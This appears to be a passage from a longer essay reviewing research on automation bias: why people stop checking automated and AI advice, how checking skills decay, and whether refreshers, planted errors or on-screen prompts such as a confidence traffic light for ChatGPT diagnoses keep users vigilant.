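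The rule leaves out the harm that checks can do. Suppose a check leads a person to overrule correct advice 5% of the time, and each such error also loses 10 units. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 units per check, which is more than the net gain of 0.3 units the check would otherwise bring.

The best evidence that effort matters comes from AutoCAMS, where students skipped more of the necessary steps when checking was laborious. But effort can't be the whole reason. Checking the faults was equally laborious for everyone, yet students with the most automated version of AFIRA skipped the most steps. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students left out adjustments when checking because AFIRA made such adjustments for them during repairs. They may also have found the adjustments harder because they were out of practice.

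### When the rule gives the wrong answer

People can follow this rule perfectly and still check too little if they overestimate the aid. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, as the trainer said, and a person gives this statement as much weight as ten verdicts. By Trattner's formula, seven correct verdicts in a row would raise the person's estimate to 94%, just above the point where checking stops being worthwhile. About 48% of people would see the aid get its first seven cases right and would stop checking, even though each check would still gain them 0.3 units on average.

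People who check too little might not discover their mistake, because they see fewer of the aid's errors, while people who check too much keep seeing that most checks find nothing. A person who gave the trainer's statement as much weight as 100 of the aid's verdicts would need to see more than 60 correct verdicts in a row before they stopped checking. An aid that errs once in ten cases would almost never produce a run that long.

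An aid's average accuracy can also be misleading for a particular case. Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time overall but only 88% of the time on unusual cases, which make up a tenth of the total. With the costs above, checking an unusual case saves 0.96 units and checking an ordinary one saves less than 0.1. Someone who knows only the 98% figure will skip checking both kinds of case.

The rule also fails when the loss falls on somebody else. If a doctor misses a disease because the software missed it, the patient bears most of the harm, while the doctor does all the work of checking. Suppose only 2 of the 10 units of loss fall on the doctor. If the aid is right 90% of the time, checking it saves the doctor 0.16 units but takes effort equal to 0.5, so a purely self-interested doctor would skip the check, even though it saves the doctor and patient 0.8 units together. Most doctors care about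 their patients, but one who has 40 scans to read before lunch feels the effort of each check immediately and may never hear about the harm.

If people have stopped checking because it takes too much time or effort, they should start again as soon as errors have worse consequences or checking becomes easier, without more training or another failure of the aid. They should also keep checking their most important cases while they neglect the rest, a pattern that a study would miss if it reported only one average for all cases.

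### Forgetting how to check, and when

Some of the loss is probably ordinary forgetting. In the experiments with computer games designed to reduce bias, the effect on confirmation bias roughly halved in eight weeks. The players were not using an automated aid, so neither growing trust in one nor the effort of checking it can explain the decline.

People lose many kinds of skill when they don't use them. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. It found almost no loss immediately after training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. After a loss that large, the average person performs worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training. Mental skills and skills that depend on accuracy faded more than physical skills and skills that depend on speed. Checking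 a diagnosis is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so it is likely to be among the skills that fade more.

A later review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found that skills decay more after longer periods without use and on tasks that demand more thought. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills that involve some physical movement. It criticises the earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after short delays. The loss after a year is therefore less certain than the loss after a few weeks.

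These reviews deal with skills that people don't use, but someone who works with an aid every day may still use part of the skill. An operator who checks every diagnosis practises opening the right gauges. But if the aid errs once in 200 cases, the operator practises recognising a contradiction only once in 200 checks. The operator could keep the routine while the ability to notice an error fades, and would then resemble the AutoCAMS students who opened every gauge but missed what the gauges showed.

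People can also remember a skill but not realise that a case calls for it. An operator who learned to compare two nitrogen readings may not think to do the same with oxygen. To find out whether people have forgotten a check or only missed the need for it, a researcher could point out the cases that require it without explaining how to do it. If people then check correctly, they still have the skill.

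### Trattner's prediction about people's own checks

Trattner's formula for perceived reliability is part of a larger model of what people retain from working with an AI. The model deals with people who judge whether evidence supports a claim while an assistant offers its own verdict. After each claim, a source other than the assistant explains the correct answer and the rule behind it. The model has four steps:

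1. People update their estimate of the assistant's reliability.
2. The more reliable it seems, the less likely they are to check the evidence themselves. They also check less if it takes more effort, and more if they are confident in their own judgment.
3. Each check strengthens their memory of the rule. Reading the explanation without having checked adds much less.
4. The memory weakens over time. The stronger it still is when a new claim comes up, the more likely people are to recognise that the rule applies.

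Each check's contribution shrinks by a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. In a simplified version with a fixed decay rate of 0.5, a check contributes half as much after four days as after one, and a tenth as much after 100. In the full model, the contributions of checks spread out over time last longer than those of checks made close together.

The model's main claim is that people retain mainly the checks they make themselves, whatever made them check. If so, correct advice makes people check less now and deprives them of practice that would have helped them judge claims later.

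Trattner simulated the model with 1,000 sets of assumptions. On average, simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the assistant was always right, and 57% when they knew it made errors and encountered some. Ninety days later, without the assistant, those who had encountered errors typically scored 3.6 percentage points higher than those who had not. Among people whose assistant was always right, those who were more accurate during practice tended to do worse later, because their accuracy had come from copying the assistant. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and no real people took part.

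The claim is therefore an untested prediction, but Trattner describes how to test it. Some people would get exercises they could complete by copying the assistant's verdict. Others would have to say which change in the evidence would alter the right answer. The verdict doesn't contain that information, so they would have to check the evidence themselves. In both groups, researchers would tell half the people that the assistant sometimes errs, although it would always be right.

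If this warning works only by making people check more, it should help people who could copy the system's answer but not those who are checking anyway. A rival theory is that doubt also makes people think harder during each check, in which case the warning should help both groups.

The two theories would be hard to tell apart. In the simulation, even when doubt doubled what people learned from each check, the warning raised the second group's later scores by only 0.9 points. Ruling out a difference of two points would take about 530 people in each condition, so a study that found no difference could still have missed a small effect of doubt.

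Some evidence doesn't easily fit the claim. Beginners often learn well by studying solutions that others have worked out, and Trattner accepts that the predicted benefits would shrink if the same were true here. He also describes experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Some people gave an answer first and then saw what the AI recommended and why, but they learned no more this way than from simple feedback on their answers. Trattner considers this result outside his theory because the AI supplied the explanation along with its recommendation.

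The model also holds people's earlier skills constant and assumes that they always find out the right answer, so it can't predict how quickly a trained doctor's judgment would decline during daily use of software whose errors go unnoticed.

### Telling the explanations apart

One experiment could test several of the predictions. Researchers would give everyone the same training, then randomly assign people to spend three months either with an aid that is nearly always right or with no aid. Afterward, they would ask participants how often they think the aid errs and test how well they check it. They would then make errors more serious and repeat the test.

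| If the benefit fades because | After three months without the aid | After three months with the aid, people think errors are | When an error becomes more costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rebuilds trust | Benefit remains | Rarer than before | Checking changes little |
| Rare errors carry too little weight | Benefit remains | About as common as they are | Checking changes little |
| Checking no longer seems worthwhile | Benefit remains | Rare enough to ignore at the old cost | Checking rises at once |
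| People forget how to check | Benefit fades | Possibly as common as before | People check more but still miss errors |

The results would probably be less clear-cut than the table, because one cause can lead to another. A person might stop checking in the first month because it seems pointless and have forgotten how by the third. Making errors more consequential would restore good checking in the first month but not in the third, so researchers would need to test a separate group at each time.

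## Refreshers, planted errors and prompts during work

The remedy depends on why training fades. If people forget, an employer can repeat the lesson. If errors are too rare to affect what people do, software can plant some. If checking everything takes too much effort, a prompt on the screen can point out the cases that need checking. The effect of a refresher can outlast the session because it changes what a person knows. Planted errors change what people expect to see, perhaps only while the planting continues, and a prompt may help only while it is on the screen.

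### Refreshers against misinformation

Researchers have tested refreshers in detail for training against misinformation. This training, called inoculation, warns people about manipulation and lets them practise on weakened examples. In the online game Bad News, for instance, players learn the usual tricks by spreading their own fake news on a simulated social network.

*Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) compared people who had played Bad News with people who had played Tetris. The Bad News players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. In an experiment where the researchers tested 151 people at regular intervals, the effect lasted at least three months. In another, with 194 people and no regular tests, it was no longer significant after two months. The tests may have worked as refreshers, because judging headlines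 made people use what they had learned. In a third experiment, the researchers found no sign that people had just memorised their earlier answers.

Even a single test right after training may help the benefit last. *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports that the effects of a video or a game faded quickly unless people were tested right afterwards. Retention figures from other studies may also depend on such a test. Players of the bias games, for example, took one right after playing, so an employer who used the same games without the test might see less of the benefit last.

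*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) then tested refreshers directly in five experiments with 11,759 people. The lessons were a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game, and a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some people got a refresher eight or nine days later. The table shows the advantage over untrained people in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

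| Lesson | Right after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days, no refresher | After 29 days, with refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

People who got a refresher for the text did better than people who had read it only once, but the difference was not significant. The refresher group had also had their latest lesson 21 days before the final test, compared with 29 days for the other group, which could explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would include people who read the text for the first time on the day the others got their refresher.

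The video experiment is more informative because it compared three refreshers. One repeated the original video, another only warned people again about the threat of misinformation, and the third only explained again how to recognise manipulative language. The explanation worked best, with an effect of 0.44. The repeated video (0.25) and the warning (0.26) had about the same effect as no refresher (0.23). The warning did not even make people feel more motivated to resist misinformation.

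Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long the effect lasts depends mainly on how well people remember the lesson. In all five experiments, people who remembered more also resisted misinformation better. But the refresher results fit this conclusion less well. The repeated video raised scores on a quiz about the original lesson slightly more than the explanation did (by 0.66 points compared with 0.54), but it did much less to help people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. Perhaps the explanation helped people both remember the lesson and use it.

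### From fake headlines to wrong advice

The result would apply to automated aids only if people stop checking mainly because they forget how. A refresher on comparing two nitrogen readings would help an AutoCAMS operator who had forgotten how to do it. It would do little for one who remembered but had decided, after 300 correct diagnoses from the aid, that the comparison wasn't worth the effort.

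The task would also have to be similar for these results to carry over. People in the misinformation experiments had the headline or post in front of them and had to rate it, so they could hardly avoid judging it, whereas an operator can confirm a diagnosis without checking any gauges. The warning's failure suggests that the yearly reminders employers often send staff about software mistakes may not work either. But the explanation that worked in those experiments may not help operators.

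Refreshers also have to come often enough, which can be expensive when errors are rare. Suppose an operator sees one diagnosis a day from an aid that errs once in 200, and takes a ten-minute refresher every three weeks. The operator then takes nearly ten refreshers for each error the aid makes. If the refreshers cut the chance of following a wrong diagnosis from 40% to 20%, the employer pays for about eight hours of them to prevent one mistake. That is worthwhile if the mistake could destroy a plant, but not if it takes an hour to fix. The same calculation applies to the recurrent training that regulators require of pilots, although that training covers many skills at once.

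### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport security screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. To remind them of threats as they work, airports use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Right after making a decision, the screener learns that the weapon was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes three purposes: making threats more common, giving screeners feedback that their ordinary work lacks, and letting the employer measure performance.

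Planted errors are needed because of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people in an artificial baggage task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when 50% did. Wrong advice from a good aid is also rare, so people who look for it may miss it for the same reason.

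*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. However, the airports that adopted it may have differed in other ways, such as how much they spent on training, and outsiders can't easily check because the performance data are classified.

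### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments show more clearly what planted targets do. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and others had people search images of bags for guns and knives, which were rare. Partway through the task, the researchers showed them a burst of bags, half of which contained a weapon. After each bag in the burst, people learned whether they had been right and saw any weapon circled in red. According to Becker and colleagues, people then missed fewer of the rare weapons, for which they got no feedback. The burst used different guns and knives from the rest of the task, so people had not just memorised a few pictures.

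The improvement outlasted the burst, at least within the session. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, attributes this to a shift in expectations. People judged how common weapons were from the bags on which they got feedback, and so became more willing to report one. Their false impression can survive where nobody learns about their misses, as at an airport checkpoint. It would probably fade faster in a job with regular feedback on outcomes.

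Becker and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler images. In the first of four versions, 102 students looked for a T among similar letters in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback made students find more of the rare Ts, whether they came in one burst or were scattered through the task. Students were also about a quarter of a second slower to decide that a display contained no T.

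Another version had two targets, T and O. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking in a third version suggested a reason. Students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had met most often in the planted displays, but they didn't look at more letters overall. The same limit appeared in AutoCAMS, where practice with missed faults did not visibly protect students against false diagnoses.

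In the fourth version, planted targets helped even when students got no feedback on them and could not tell them from the real ones. Feedback seemed to help mainly with the target that was rarely planted.

### Planting errors in an aid's advice

An employer could do something similar with an automated aid by having the software occasionally show wrong advice, wait for the user's decision, and then reveal the error. In the 2025 and 2026 trials of doctors with AI training, researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to measure the doctors' reliance rather than to improve it. The experiments with AFIRA's failures are closer to what an employer would want, although the students met those failures in a simulator.

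Planting errors in real work is harder with AI advice than with luggage screening. When a program adds a gun to an X-ray of a bag, the gun is certainly fake. But if a program changes an AI's diagnosis of a current patient, the original diagnosis might have been wrong and the planted "error" might be correct. The safest method is to mix old cases with known outcomes into the day's work and give wrong advice on those. The software must also stop users who accept the wrong advice from acting on it.

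Suppose that a radiologist reads 1,000 scans with an aid that is wrong about five of them, and that the hospital adds 20 old scans with wrong advice. The benefits and costs might look like this:

| | Without planted errors | With planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught, out of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Right advice rejected, out of 995 | 10 | 20 |
| Extra scans to read | 0 | 20 |

The hospital misses two fewer errors but makes ten more wrong rejections and spends time reading 20 scans. Ignoring the reading time, this is worthwhile if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

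Whether planted errors increase wrong rejections is uncertain. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, which stayed below about 2%, and took this as a sign that students had become better at finding targets. But a T is easy to recognise once a person looks at it, so even a much more suspicious student would rarely report one that wasn't there. According to the meta-analysis, Wolfe's results suggest that people became more willing to report targets in general, which would produce more false alarms with ambiguous scans.

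Planted targets can add more time to a task than they seem to. In Becker's fourth version, 150 displays contained 30 real targets, and planting 50 more raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, or fewer than two extra targets. With feedback, the planted displays added about four and a half minutes to a task that took less than eight. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people read each scan. A hospital that already uses two readers would therefore have little reason to replace one of them with planted cases.

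Users may also learn to tell planted errors from real ones. If someone at the hospital writes the wrong advice by hand, it may be cruder than the aid's own mistakes or differ in style. In the example above, 20 of the 25 errors are planted. A radiologist who caught all 20 and none of the real ones would have a perfect record, because the hospital can score only the errors it knows about. To detect this, the hospital would have to follow up some patients to find real errors, then compare how often the radiologist caught each kind. Planting errors that the aid made in the past would make the two kinds harder to tell apart.

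### Making people think before they see the answer

Prompts are often easier to introduce because they change only the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an influential early test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, but built it into the software instead of teaching people a rule. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but in a quarter of the meals it overlooked the right ingredient.

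Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others worked with one of three forcing designs:

- They had to choose an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong, 64% of the people who saw its suggestion at once picked the same wrong ingredient, compared with 48% of those with a forcing design. The forcing designs raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People who worked without AI got 49% of these meals right, so the forcing designs removed less than half of the harm. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that making people answer first works better than the other two.

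Across all the meals, the forcing designs brought no improvement: people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain on meals where it was wrong. If the AI had erred in fewer than a quarter of cases, as most useful aids do, the same changes could have made people less accurate overall.

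People also tended to like and trust the software less in the conditions where they did better when its suggestions were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found larger benefits among people who enjoy mental effort, but this depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, but only those who enjoy effort became significantly better at also choosing the best replacement.

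*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends this research to writing with AI. It warns that too much disruption can add mental load, worsen performance or reduce trust. One way to limit the disruption is to interrupt people only when the advice looks doubtful.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt of this kind on 72 doctors who had AI training, randomly assigned to two groups. Everyone diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a percentage and a coloured light rating the recommendation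 for each case.

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light depended on the average confidence that three language models assigned to the recommendation. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that but below 100%, and green meant that it was 100%.

Doctors with the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases rose by an average of about 15 points. But the score covered all six cases, so some of the benefit may have come from doctors following good advice more readily when the light was favourable. The accuracy figure and the light always appeared together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

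The prompt told doctors to think, but it also gave them a second opinion on each recommendation. A doctor could have scored higher just by distrusting every recommendation with a red light. That doctor would be relying on the light instead of on ChatGPT, and might be misled when the light was wrong.

The light may also work less well on ChatGPT's real mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, and GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated the recommendations. A model can often detect an error it would not have made, but it is less likely to detect its own, and the other two models may share some of its mistakes. A fairer test would use cases that ChatGPT had got wrong on its own, including some where the light failed to turn red.

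### After the prompt disappears

Neither experiment shows that a prompt has a lasting benefit. The doctors in Qazi's trial completed all their cases in a single session of about 75 minutes, and the treatment group had the prompt available throughout. Buçinca and colleagues also measured the effect of each design while people were using it.

The meal experiment could offer a first clue. Each person worked with two designs, one after the other, so some people used a forcing design before one that showed suggestions immediately. If they then followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who started without forcing, the habit would have lasted for at least a few minutes.

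Little of the benefit would probably remain once the traffic light was removed. In the nutrition experiments that Trattner describes, answering before seeing the AI's recommendation taught people no more than simple feedback did. Doctors may learn even less from a traffic light, because it marks which advice they should check. After a year of using it, a doctor has had little practice judging this alone and may assume that advice without a red light is correct. If the hospital then switched to software without the light, that doctor could make more mistakes than one who had never used the light.

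To find out, a hospital could give the light to half its doctors for three months, switch it off, and then test both halves with the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Some doctors could meanwhile get a version that, before showing the colour, asks them to name a finding that would contradict the diagnosis. That version would take longer per case, but they would practise the check they need when the light is gone.
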